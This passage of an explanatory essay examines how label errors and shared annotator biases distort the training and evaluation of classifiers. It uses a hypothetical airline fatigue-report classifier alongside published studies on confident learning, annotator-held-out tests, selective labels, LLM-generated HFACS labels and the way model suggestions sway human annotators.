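*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Crowd workers reviewed some of the flagged cases, with five workers checking each, and confirmed 51% of those flags on average. The workers saw the classifier's suggested label beside the original one, which may have swayed some of them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

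These are minimum figures because the workers saw only flagged cases. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the first estimate was 6%. Experts then checked 1,000 unflagged photographs and found problems with 16% of the labels. This raised the estimate to nearly 20%, because 89% of the collection was unflagged. More than half of the additional problems were photographs that showed both the labelled object and another one, so the share of plainly wrong labels is lower. Even so, checking only the flagged photographs missed most of the problems, as checking only the tagged reports would at the airline.

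The labels flagged as errors may also differ from those people would pick out. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in a set of small photographs did not match those people recognised.

### Automated checking in 2025 and 2026

Results from recent tests of confident learning vary widely with the data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on image collections with known errors, some made by people and some added artificially. On average, the method flagged 93 labels for every 100 that were wrong, and 85% of its flags were correct.

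Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the test portion of the tobacco documents, where their review had found 11.8% of labels wrong or doubtful. Across 11 classifiers, it estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. It found the fewest wrong labels when used with the classifier that was most accurate against the old labels.

Larson and Leach give the most likely explanation for confident learning's poor results, which is that the errors follow conventions a classifier can learn. One page in the collection reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" and belongs to no category, but most copies are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test set, including the 11 with other labels. Documents that fit no category account for about half of the wrong labels in the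 collection, but they don't seem to explain the poor results, because confident learning found their errors about as often as it found errors with a clear correction.

Other detectors have similar limits. Once a large network has memorised its wrong labels, its predictions match them and they no longer stand out. Li and colleagues instead examine which of the network's internal numbers would change if it trained further on each case. They compare that pattern with the average pattern for each label, and flag a case if it fits another label better. Across their main tests, 94% to 98% of the flags were correct, and the method found 31% to 72% of the errors. It was weakest on easily confused categories. On one set of photographs, it found 54% of errors between unrelated categories but only 28% of those between similar ones. The average patterns come from the labels on file, so a convention that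 the whole office follows would shift them too, and the method would probably miss it.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors and found that none was best in every setting. In its main test, each method flagged as many cases as there were wrong labels, a number that an office usually doesn't know before an audit. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) used 19 data sets whose errors came from simple labelling rules, which is closer to the airline's problem. However, its validation data contained only correct labels, and the airline would need an audit to get such data.

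A model that has never trained on the labels under audit is more likely to reveal a convention in them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models judge whether short texts were consistent with their sources, and looked for disagreements with the existing labels. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples without seeing either answer. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the data set. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. But the researchers accepted every label that the models agreed with, so they could not find errors that models and annotators shared.

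*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the answers of 114 models to find wrong answer keys in multiple-choice tests. Stronger models match a correct key more often than weaker models do, so a key that they match less often is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, excluding subjective questions. A language model judged the keys after weighing the opinions of several others, so the figure could include mistakes that the models share. Many of the wrong keys came from mechanical rules, such as marking an answer correct because it followed a required format.

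One of the 114 models, trained to score the quality of answers, matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its developers trained it on overlapping data or tuned it too closely to these tests. If either is true, the model has learned the errors in the keys and is of little use for finding them.

Software can help the airline decide which reports to read first. The auditors still need a random sample of the unflagged reports, because most of the mention rule's errors will be there.

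### Checking the auditors

Auditors can share the bias they are supposed to detect. If they too follow the mention rule, they will find no fatigue in any of the 200 untagged reports. The usual calculation would then suggest that the true share is probably below 1.5%, or fewer than about 13 missed cases, when there are really 80. That calculation allows for chance in drawing the sample but assumes that every judgement is correct. Auditors can also inflate the estimate. If they wrongly found fatigue in 2% of the 181 reports where it played no part, the estimate would rise from 80 missed cases to about 95.

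Auditors can also inherit a bias through their instructions. The makers of the tobacco collection never published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach based their criteria on how the documents were already sorted. Bank checks appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Checks made up 8.8% of the budget documents reviewed and 3.8% of the invoices, so Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget". This is a reasonable way to make a category consistent when nobody knows what its makers intended, but at the airline it would turn the mention rule into the definition of fatigue, because every tagged report mentions tiredness.

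The safety office should therefore ask who trained the auditors and who wrote their criteria. It can also test them by mixing in reports from incidents that investigators have already resolved. Half could come from tired crews who didn't mention fatigue, and half from rested crews who did. Auditors who judge fatigue by whether the report mentions it will get all of these wrong, even if their kappa is high.

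Another check is to have auditors judge each report from the text alone, then again with the roster and sleep history. In the invented data, the text conflicts with the facts in 120 of the 1,000 reports, so auditors who use the extra evidence should change their judgments fairly often. If they rarely do, the office should find out why before it relies on their estimate.

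## Testing the model on evidence its annotators did not shape

Developers usually test a classifier by held-out validation. They set aside a random share of the labelled cases, train on the rest, and count how often the classifier matches the labels on the held-out cases. This shows when a classifier has only memorised its training examples. But the same people labelled both sets, so any bias they share affects the test as well as the training.

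Suppose the airline trains the classifier on 800 of its 1,000 reports and tests it on the other 200. Its analysts followed the mention rule but made random mistakes in applying it to 2% of reports. The classifier has learned the rule exactly, so it matches about 196 of the 200 test labels. Fatigue contributed in 40 of the test reports, and the classifier flags 24 of these and wrongly flags 8 others. The table gives its accuracy, its precision (the share of flags that are right) and its recall (the share of cases it finds).

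| | Against the held-out labels | Against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 88% |
| Precision | 98% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

A larger test set or many random splits would only make the figures in the left-hand column more precise. The worse of two classifiers can also score higher on this test. A classifier that judged fatigue correctly in every report would match only about 86% of the labels, so a developer who chose by held-out score would reject it.

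A stronger test has to change something that a random split keeps the same, such as the annotators, the site, the wording of the reports or the source of the right answers.

### Annotators the model has not seen

Suppose the former freight pilot, who tags almost every night flight as fatigue-related, labels all the night flights. A random split puts some of his tags in the training data and some in the test data, so copying his habit raises the classifier's score. If the developer trains on the other analysts' reports and tests on his, the score will probably fall, because nothing in their labels links night flights with fatigue. But they labelled no night flights, so the score might fall even if his tags were right. His colleagues would have to label some of the same reports to help the developer tell whether his tags are biased.

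In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran three experiments on this problem, using three datasets of examples written by paid online workers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences labeled for whether the second follows from the first.

In the first experiment, they gave the language model BERT an identifier for the worker along with each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

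The second experiment tested whether a model could identify the workers from the text alone. For the five most productive workers in CommonsenseQA, F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The model also identified the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, with a score of 0.8. It did poorly on MNLI, with scores below 0.5. A model may therefore be able to exploit a worker's habits without being given the worker's ID.

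In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues tested models on examples written by workers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA they held out five groups of five workers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random splits for every group. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. Accuracy fell by up to about 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, but rose for some groups. The exact size of the 23-point drop on OpenBookQA is uncertain because that group wrote only about 44 questions, or 0.8% of the dataset.

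Geva and colleagues tested whether the held-out workers had written harder questions. They took the most productive workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each one's examples into the training data. In the two multiple-choice collections, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the questions were unfamiliar rather than hard. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which is far larger and depends less on a few workers.

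These workers wrote the examples and supplied the answers, so the drops reflect their phrasing and choice of topics as well as their judgement. At the airline, pilots write the reports and analysts label them, so holding out a group of pilots would be as close to this experiment as holding out a group of analysts.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied only labels. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated qualities such as offensiveness and politeness in texts they did not write, including tweets, emails and conversations with AI systems. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text, with or without the person's identifier and demographic details (age, gender, race and education).

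For new texts rated by annotators seen in training, the identifier improved predictions much more than the demographic details did. Neither helped noticeably with new annotators. An identifier cannot help with an annotator the model has never seen, but demographic details could have if the model had learned how they relate to ratings. Among annotators seen in training, the details mainly helped with those whose combination of details was unique and so worked like an identifier.

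So annotators have personal habits that a model can learn from labels alone. The collections can't establish whether those habits are biases, because they include no independent answer to whether a comment is offensive. Most classifiers also receive no annotator identifier, so they can use an annotator's habits only if something in the case identifies the annotator. For example, a night flight would identify the analyst if one analyst had labelled all the night flights.

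Orlikowski and colleagues let the same text appear in both the training and test data, rated by different people. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) does the same in its test on new annotators. This design isolates the effect of changing the annotators, but a developer whose classifier will also be used on new texts should hold out both annotators and texts.

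Testing a classifier on labels from a held-out annotator does not reveal a habit that all the annotators share. If the airline trains on four analysts who follow the mention rule and tests on a fifth who also follows it, the classifier will match 98% of the labels again.

### Another site and the real mix of cases

Testing a classifier at another site or on data from a later period can show that it relies on local details. The intensive-care researchers took classifiers trained in Glasgow and tested them on patients from Bern. At the airline, such a test could reveal that a classifier recognises an office by its word for a flight, or a year by the name of a new aircraft. It won't reveal that a classifier has learned the mention rule if the new office follows the same rule.

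Wang and colleagues trained their hospital incident classifiers on reports from one Australian state's reporting system, with equal numbers of each incident type. They then tested the classifiers on a balanced set from the same system, on a set with the real mix of incidents, and on reports with the real mix from a teaching hospital that used different reporting software. The overall F1 score for incident type was 78.3% on the balanced set, 73.9% on the real mix and 68.5% at the teaching hospital.

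The classifiers still did well on falls at the teaching hospital, with an F1 score of 88.8%. But they found only 20 of the 86 reports of mistaken patient identity there, compared with 22 of 26 in the balanced test. The rarity of these reports can't directly explain the drop, because recall is calculated only from the true cases. Staff at the hospital may have described such events differently, or reported different kinds of them.

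The same three experts checked the incident types in both systems. This makes the scores easier to compare, but a bias shared by all three would not lower the score at the second site.

The real mix of cases had a much larger effect on precision. The table shows the results for extreme-risk incidents, the most serious of four severity levels. The flag counts in the last two rows are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

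| Test set | Share at extreme risk | Cases found | Reports flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25% | 24 of 29 | 26 | 92.3% |
| Same system, real mix | 0.5% | 21 of 25 | 188 | 11.2% |
| Teaching hospital, real mix | 0.4% | 19 of 23 | 280 | 6.8% |

Recall barely changed, so the classifier was about as good at finding extreme-risk cases as before. Precision fell because there were so many more reports that could cause a false alarm:

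precision = recall × share / (recall × share + false-alarm rate × (1 − share))

Here "share" is the proportion of reports that are true cases, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of the other reports that the classifier wrongly flags. In the balanced test, it wrongly flagged 2 of 87 less serious reports, or 2.3%. At the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 110 of the 4,812 less serious reports in the second set. Together with its 21 correct flags, that would give a precision of 16%. Most of the fall in precision from 92.3% to 11.2% therefore comes from the lower share of true cases in the second set.

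A balanced test would also overstate the precision of the airline's classifier, even with perfect labels. If the classifier has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, its precision is 92% when half the test reports involve fatigue and 75% at the real share of 20%. It would be 20% if fatigue contributed to 2% of incidents.

A classifier with low precision can still be useful. In the state system, someone who read the 188 flagged reports, about 4% of the total, would find 21 of the 25 extreme-risk incidents. Wang and colleagues argue that this is practical, because extreme-risk incidents get a thorough investigation anyway and experts could remove the false alarms first.

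They also found that 70% of the false alarms from the state system and 85% of those from the teaching hospital were reports of harm that was minor or that staff had avoided. The classifier used the words in a report but not their order, and words such as "death" and "suicide" could cause a false alarm, as happened with a report about a problem with a death certificate.

The labels were sometimes wrong as well. The same review found 18 incidents involving patient deaths that people had failed to rate as extreme risk. Even if all 18 were among the roughly 470 flagged reports, only about one in eight flags would have been right.

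### Edited reports

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on certain words can test this by editing reports. Suppose a crew had been on duty for 13 hours, missed two radio calls and wrote that they were tired. The developer deletes only the remark about being tired. This doesn't change what happened on the flight, so a good classifier should still flag the report, but one that has learned the mention rule won't. If the developer made the same edit to all 120 reports in which fatigue contributed and the text mentions tiredness, a classifier that had learned the rule would flag none of them.

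The developer can also add "we were both tired" to reports from well-rested crews whose incidents had an obvious mechanical cause. A classifier that has learned the rule will flag all of these reports.

Some change in the score is reasonable, because a mention of tiredness is evidence of fatigue. The developer should therefore choose reports in which the remaining facts are enough to establish fatigue, and have someone with the roster and sleep history confirm this. The developer can also delete an unrelated remark, perhaps about the weather, from the same reports. If that changes the classifier's answers just as often, the classifier may be reacting to the editing itself.

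This test needs no new incidents, and it can expose a bias that every annotator shares. But it only checks the words that someone thinks to edit. Deleting "tired" leaves "exhausted" and "a long day", and a classifier that ignores all three may still rely on another shortcut. The test also doesn't show how many fatigue cases the classifier misses in ordinary use.

### Outcomes as the reference

To measure that, the airline needs a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the construct, obtained independently of the labels under test. For fatigue, investigators could judge each incident from scratch, as in a label audit. If they did this for 200 randomly chosen reports kept out of training, the airline would get figures close to those in the right-hand column of the table that compares the classifier with what happened.

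Recall would be the least certain estimate, because it is calculated only from the true cases in the sample. With about 40 fatigue cases, a recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Sometimes the people affected can provide the reference. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades may miss something inside it.

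A team of American researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, instead of the radiologists' grades. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on the scale the researchers used. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades removed 9% of this gap, while adjusting for the network's predictions removed 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs related to pain that the grades did not capture. Training on the grades would not have rewarded a network for using those signs, and a held-out test against the grades would have lowered its score for using them.

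The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of label. The network's predictions accounted for almost five times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. When the researchers retrained it without any Black patients, its predictions accounted for 2.3 times as much as the grades, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse groups of the same size.

Pain is different from joint damage, and it has many causes that an X-ray cannot show. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not determine which features it used. It might have detected patients' race from the images and used that to predict pain, but it also outperformed the grades within racial groups, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

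Researchers can also use patients' reports to test experts and a program side by side. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* compared clinicians' and a neural network's Kellgren–Lawrence grades for 359 people aged 71 to 80 in Hertfordshire, England. It used the AUC to measure how well each set of grades separated people with pain or impaired function from those without. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the problem ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The clinicians' grades scored between 0.65 and 0.70, and the network's did about as well among women. A test that treated the clinicians' grades as correct could not have shown how weakly they were related to pain.

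Outcomes can be biased too. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the software that identified patients for extra care using cost as a proxy label for need. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with the patients' later costs and health records.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. The developer could have tested the model on held-out cost data, even separately for each race, and found little wrong.

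At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so software that predicted costs accurately would underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if Black and White patients with the same score were equally healthy, the Black share of patients above the enrolment threshold would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

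They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients not used in training. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% for risk. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
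|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others, and a developer might have accepted any of them. But the share of Black patients in the last row is almost twice that in the first. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost label with a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

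Recorded conditions are also an imperfect reference, since a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Such measurements also depend on access to care, because someone has to take them, so the real gap could be larger than the recorded one.

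### Outcomes known only for selected cases

An outcome may be accurate but available only for cases somebody chose to investigate. Doctors order a test when they suspect a disease, so patients they wrongly consider healthy have no test result. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the airline's investigators examine only the 160 reports that the analysts tagged. The classifier that learned the mention rule flags all of them, so it appears to find every fatigue case. Its real recall is still 60%, because all the cases it misses are in reports that nobody investigated.

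A common remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that investigators rarely examine, as auditors do when they re-read only a sample of the untagged reports. This doesn't work if investigators never examine untagged reports, because there are no examined ones to give more weight to.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose using the experts' own decisions to fill such gaps. Their main example is a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which calls social workers should investigate. The county already used software that predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home. That outcome is available only for investigated calls, and it is also too narrow, since many children at risk need other kinds of help. The method has three steps:

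1. Train a model to predict the call workers' decisions, and pick out the calls for which it is at least 95% sure of the decision.
2. Estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. Discard calls where the prediction depends heavily on a few workers, or where different workers' decisions pull it in opposite directions.
3. Use the workers' decision as the label for the remaining calls and the observed outcome for all others, then train a new model on these combined labels.

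The second step is needed because only one worker handles each call and different shifts get different kinds of calls. A model might assign high confidence to a decision only because one person on the night shift always makes it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the method to 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014. They judged the models partly by whether the social worker found the allegations substantiated and whether the family was offered services, two outcomes they had kept out of training. The model trained on placements alone tended to give calls with these outcomes too low a priority. A model trained on the workers' decisions did better on those calls but was much worse at predicting placements. The model trained on the combined labels did better than the placement-only model on substantiated calls and services, and predicted placements about as well.

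This test has the same gap as the data, because all three outcomes exist only for investigated calls. The agency's staff also decide whether allegations are substantiated and which services to offer. If they share the call workers' assumptions about which families are risky, these outcomes are only partly independent of the decisions being tested.

The method assumes that when experts agree, they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested what happens when experts agree but are wrong, using emergency-department records and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. Because the researchers had defined which patients really needed it, they could calculate each model's AUC against the correct labels.

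| Simulated bias | Trained on outcomes | Trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handled the first three biases because it adopts only decisions that are nearly certain and do not depend on a few experts. In the last row, the experts' prejudice met both conditions, so the method treated it as expertise.

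The mention rule would do the same at the airline. The analysts agree on almost every report, so the method would use their tags as labels throughout and discard the investigators' findings, including the correct ones. The new classifier, trained on those tags, would be no better than the old one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the combined labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulations, the gap between women and men shifted by 10 to 21 percentage points under the first three biases and by 59 points under the last. A very large shift is a reason to investigate but not proof of bias, because a model that corrected an old injustice would also change who gets selected. The developer must also know which groups to compare. At the airline, the relevant comparison is between reports that mention tiredness and reports that do not,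 which a routine check by age, sex or race would miss.

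## Labels made by language models

A language model can read the airline's codebook and label all 1,000 incident reports within an hour. It won't start skimming paragraphs late in the afternoon, so it removes one source of random error. But training already averages out much of that error, and biases are harder to remove. Which biases reach the final classifier depends on how the office uses the model.

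### Three ways to use a model

The simplest method is to give a language model the codebook and a report, and keep its answer as the label. This saves a great deal of work, because the model needs only written definitions and perhaps a few examples. By comparison, *Crossing the AI Threshold* (Hinson, Bynum and colleagues, 2025) describes AVIAN-S, a classifier for voluntary aviation safety reports that learned from more than 70,000 manually labelled samples.

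People still write the codebook, word the prompt and choose the model. If the codebook contains the mention rule, the model will follow it. If the codebook doesn't define "contributed", the answers will depend on associations from the model's training text, which nobody at the airline chose. The former freight pilot's bias did little harm because the other four analysts could outvote it, but when a single model labels every report, there are no other labels to offset its bias.

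An office can also use the model's labels to train a smaller classifier that is cheaper to run. The small classifier will average out the large model's occasional errors and copy its consistent ones, as it would with human labels. If the office tests the small classifier on more of the large model's labels, the test measures only how well the small classifier imitates the large model. People judge the labels mainly through spot checks because, as Munir and colleagues note, nobody can inspect every item in a machine-made data set of millions.

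Finally, the model can propose labels for analysts to confirm or correct. An analyst with the roster and sleep history can reject a label based only on the word "tired", or add one that the model missed. With this method a person reviews every report, but people tend to accept the labels the model proposes.

### Automated HFACS coding and its reference labels

In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1, to read an accident narrative and list which of ten HFACS categories apply. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same narrative and the training software adjusts the model towards the highest-scoring ones. An answer earned two points for matching the reference codes exactly and up to one point for a partial match. A second language model could add up to half a point for good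 reasoning.

On 100 test accidents, exact matches rose from 4% before training to 18% afterwards. The share of accidents with at least one correct code rose from 74% to 88%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 7% and 12% exact matches. With so few test accidents, the trained model's true exact-match rate could be between about 12% and 27%.

The reference codes came from a data set that Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning*, built from NTSB records of 15,230 American general aviation accidents between 2008 and 2024. *LLM-Driven Life-Cycle Accident Investigation in General Aviation* (Liu, 2025) describes how they made it. NTSB investigators had already recorded findings for each accident under the agency's own headings. Two human factors experts converted these findings to HFACS codes, consulting the full accident narratives.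 Where the codes conflicted with the NTSB's official probable cause, the probable cause took precedence. In describing the labelling, Liu doesn't report how often the two experts agreed.

The labels combine the investigators' judgement, the experts' reading of HFACS and a conversion table. Some of the table's conversions are questionable. For example, it converts a finding filed as a "miscellaneous" action or decision into a known deviation, the HFACS category for knowingly breaking a rule. The experts could correct such codes case by case, but some of the labels a classifier learned from may still reflect that catch-all heading. If investigators tended to leave fatigue out of the probable cause, the labels would tend to leave it out too.

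Ahmadi and colleagues wanted 100 training examples of each category, but three categories had too few real accidents, so they had GPT-5 write the missing narratives, using up to ten real ones as a guide. A classifier trained on these narratives learns what GPT-5 typically writes when asked for such an accident, which may differ from what pilots write after one. The final model did not do especially well on rare categories. When every category counted equally, it had an F1 score of 0.30, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5-mini, which had no special training for the task. It scored higher than GPT-5-mini only when common categories counted more, at 0.59 compared with 0.51.

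### What exact and partial matches measure

An exact match requires ten correct yes-or-no decisions about the same accident. If a model got each decision right 84% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right for about 17% of accidents. By the same arithmetic, two experts who agreed on 90% of the separate decisions would list identical codes for about 35% of accidents. An exact-match score of 18% is therefore hard to interpret until someone measures how often experts match the same reference. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the task as manageable for human experts, but they didn't test any.

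A partial match, by contrast, requires only one correct code, and one code is very common. The accuracy, precision and recall that Liu reports for a test on 835 accidents from the same data set imply that about 85% of those accidents carry the code for a skill-based error. A program that gave every accident only that code would therefore score about 85% on partial matches, close to the trained model's 88%. Precision and recall are more informative. About 52% of the codes the trained model assigned were in the reference (precision), and it found 69% of the reference codes (recall).

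Overlapping categories make the gap between the two scores harder to interpret. Suppose a tired crew on a tight roster decides to continue an unstable approach. The reference lists a decision error and a mental awareness problem, while the model lists a decision error and a planning problem. This counts as a partial match but not an exact one. The model may have coded the tiredness under its cause, the tight roster, as the airline's western office did, or it may have missed the tiredness, and the score would be the same either way. To tell these cases apart, reviewers would have to look at the mismatches and judge whether each code was defensible, without knowing which came from the model.

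Liu's own experiments show how large this problem can be. Liu asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a series of HFACS questions about each accident, one at a time. Going by the published percentages, GPT-4o reported a mental awareness problem, such as inattention, in about 242 of the 835 accidents. The reference listed one in 73, and the two overlapped in 52. Liu suggests that the model tends to associate unsafe acts with lapses of attention. But investigators who had already recorded a badly judged landing may also have seen no need to add that the pilot was inattentive. Counting matches can't show how many of the roughly 190 extra tags were right, so someone would have to investigate a sample of them.

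Liu also compared GPT-4o with human experts on 100 accidents, giving both only the witness narratives. GPT-4o had a marginally higher average F1 score. It did slightly better on unsafe acts and environmental conditions, and slightly worse on the pilot's condition, planning and training. This is a fairer test than most because the reference labels drew on investigations that went well beyond the narratives, but it still measures how well GPT-4o and the experts could predict the official findings, including any bias in them.

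### Repeated runs and quoted evidence

*LLM-Assisted Incident Coding for UAS Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check such labels for drone incidents. The model may only choose from a fixed list of human, technical, environmental and organisational factors, and it must quote the passage that supports each choice. The researchers run the same prompt several times with different random seeds, then make three checks:

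1. How often does the same factor appear across the runs?
2. How many words do the quoted passages have in common?
3. How well do the labels agree with those of experts who used the same taxonomy and guidelines?

Experts can then review the doubtful labels. According to the paper, the most stable labels were those with explicit support in the text, such as a direct statement of operator error. Agreement with experts was weakest for organisational factors, which are often implicit in reports. The paper concludes that the labels align strongly with expert judgement, but it gives no agreement coefficient. Its only results table covers two simple baselines without a language model, the better of which had an overall F1 score of 0.57. The framework is a sensible plan for finding unstable labels, but these results don't establish how accurate the stable ones are.

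Repeated runs of a language model, like repeat labelling by one analyst, reveal inconsistency but not consistent errors. When Liu tried an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on the HFACS questions, it consistently answered "yes" to all of them, so it would have passed a repeat test.

At the airline, a model that followed the mention rule would pass all three checks but still miss 80 of the 200 fatigue cases. It would tag the same reports on every run, quote the same remark about being tired, and match the labels of experts whose guidelines contained the rule.

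Filtering out unstable labels can make such a bias worse. Suppose a model always tags fatigue when a report mentions tiredness. When fatigue contributed but the report doesn't mention it, the model infers it on 40% of runs, from clues such as an early start. A single run would find about 32 of those 80 cases. If the office kept only tags that appeared in at least three of five runs, it would find about 25, and if it required all five runs to agree, it would find about one. Either filter would keep all 40 false tags on rested crews who mentioned tiredness. The office should send the unstable cases to someone with the rosters instead of discarding them.

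### When a model may replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a more formal way to compare a model with human annotators. At least three annotators label a shared sample, which can be fairly small. The researchers set one annotator aside and check, case by case, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest. Ties count for both. They repeat this for each annotator and use a statistical test to decide whether the model did well enough to replace that person. The model passes if it can replace at least half of the annotators.

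The test includes an allowance in the model's favor because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, whose labels cost less. With an allowance of 0.2, a model can pass with a lower success rate than the annotator's if the gap is somewhat less than 20 percentage points.

This is better than reporting a single agreement score because it compares the model with the people it would replace. It also suits tasks without a single right answer. But the other annotators are still the standard. Suppose all three of the airline's analysts follow the mention rule. A model that also follows it succeeds on 100% of reports, while a model that judges fatigue correctly succeeds on only 88%. On a large enough sample, both would pass with an allowance of 0.2, but the accurate model would fail with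 an allowance of 0.1.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where several ratings are defensible. Annotators usually have to choose one, and people and models may choose differently even when they find the same ratings acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable. The researchers then compare how often people and the model accept each rating.

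An analyst and a model might both rate "adverse mental state" and "planned inappropriate operations" as acceptable labels for a report about a tired crew on a tight roster. If each must choose one, the analyst may pick the first and the model the second, and they will appear to disagree completely, even though they would agree if they could mark both. Two raters can also pick the same label but disagree about whether any other would be acceptable.

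In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual single-choice comparison could select a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. For HFACS, their approach would help separate defensible alternatives from mistakes. It takes more work, because annotators have to consider every option, and it misses any defensible option that all the annotators reject.

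### People who confirm a model's labels

An analyst who checks proposed labels may not correct all of these errors. Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that annotators are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to reject it. In one study they cite, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), clinical experts annotated medical notes. When the software had filled in its suggestions in advance, the experts accepted some improper ones and took less initiative in adding their own. The second effect may matter more for the airline, because most of the mention rule's errors are missing tags, and to correct them an analyst has to notice fatigue where the model has proposed nothing.

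*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how suggestions from language models affect human annotators, using more than 7,000 annotations collected from 410 people on subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but did make them more confident, and the annotators adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels. Language models appeared more accurate when evaluated against these labels than against labels made without suggestions.

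Suppose a model proposes labels for the 1,000 invented reports by the mention rule and gets 120 wrong. Analysts with rosters correct half of the errors and accept the rest, so the final labels contain only 60 errors. But the model's proposals match 940 of the final labels, so it appears to be 94% accurate when it is right on only 88% of reports. Its apparent accuracy would be even higher if the analysts accepted more of its errors.

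Suggestions from a model can still be useful. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues gave students suggestions from a model trained on a small set of expert labels. Agreement between the students, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.14 higher than among students without suggestions, and their labels were also better. The researchers found that the students could generally still question a suggestion. Higher agreement alone is weak evidence that suggestions help, because two people who copy the same suggestion will agree. The improvement in quality is better evidence, although it depends on how good the experts' labels were.

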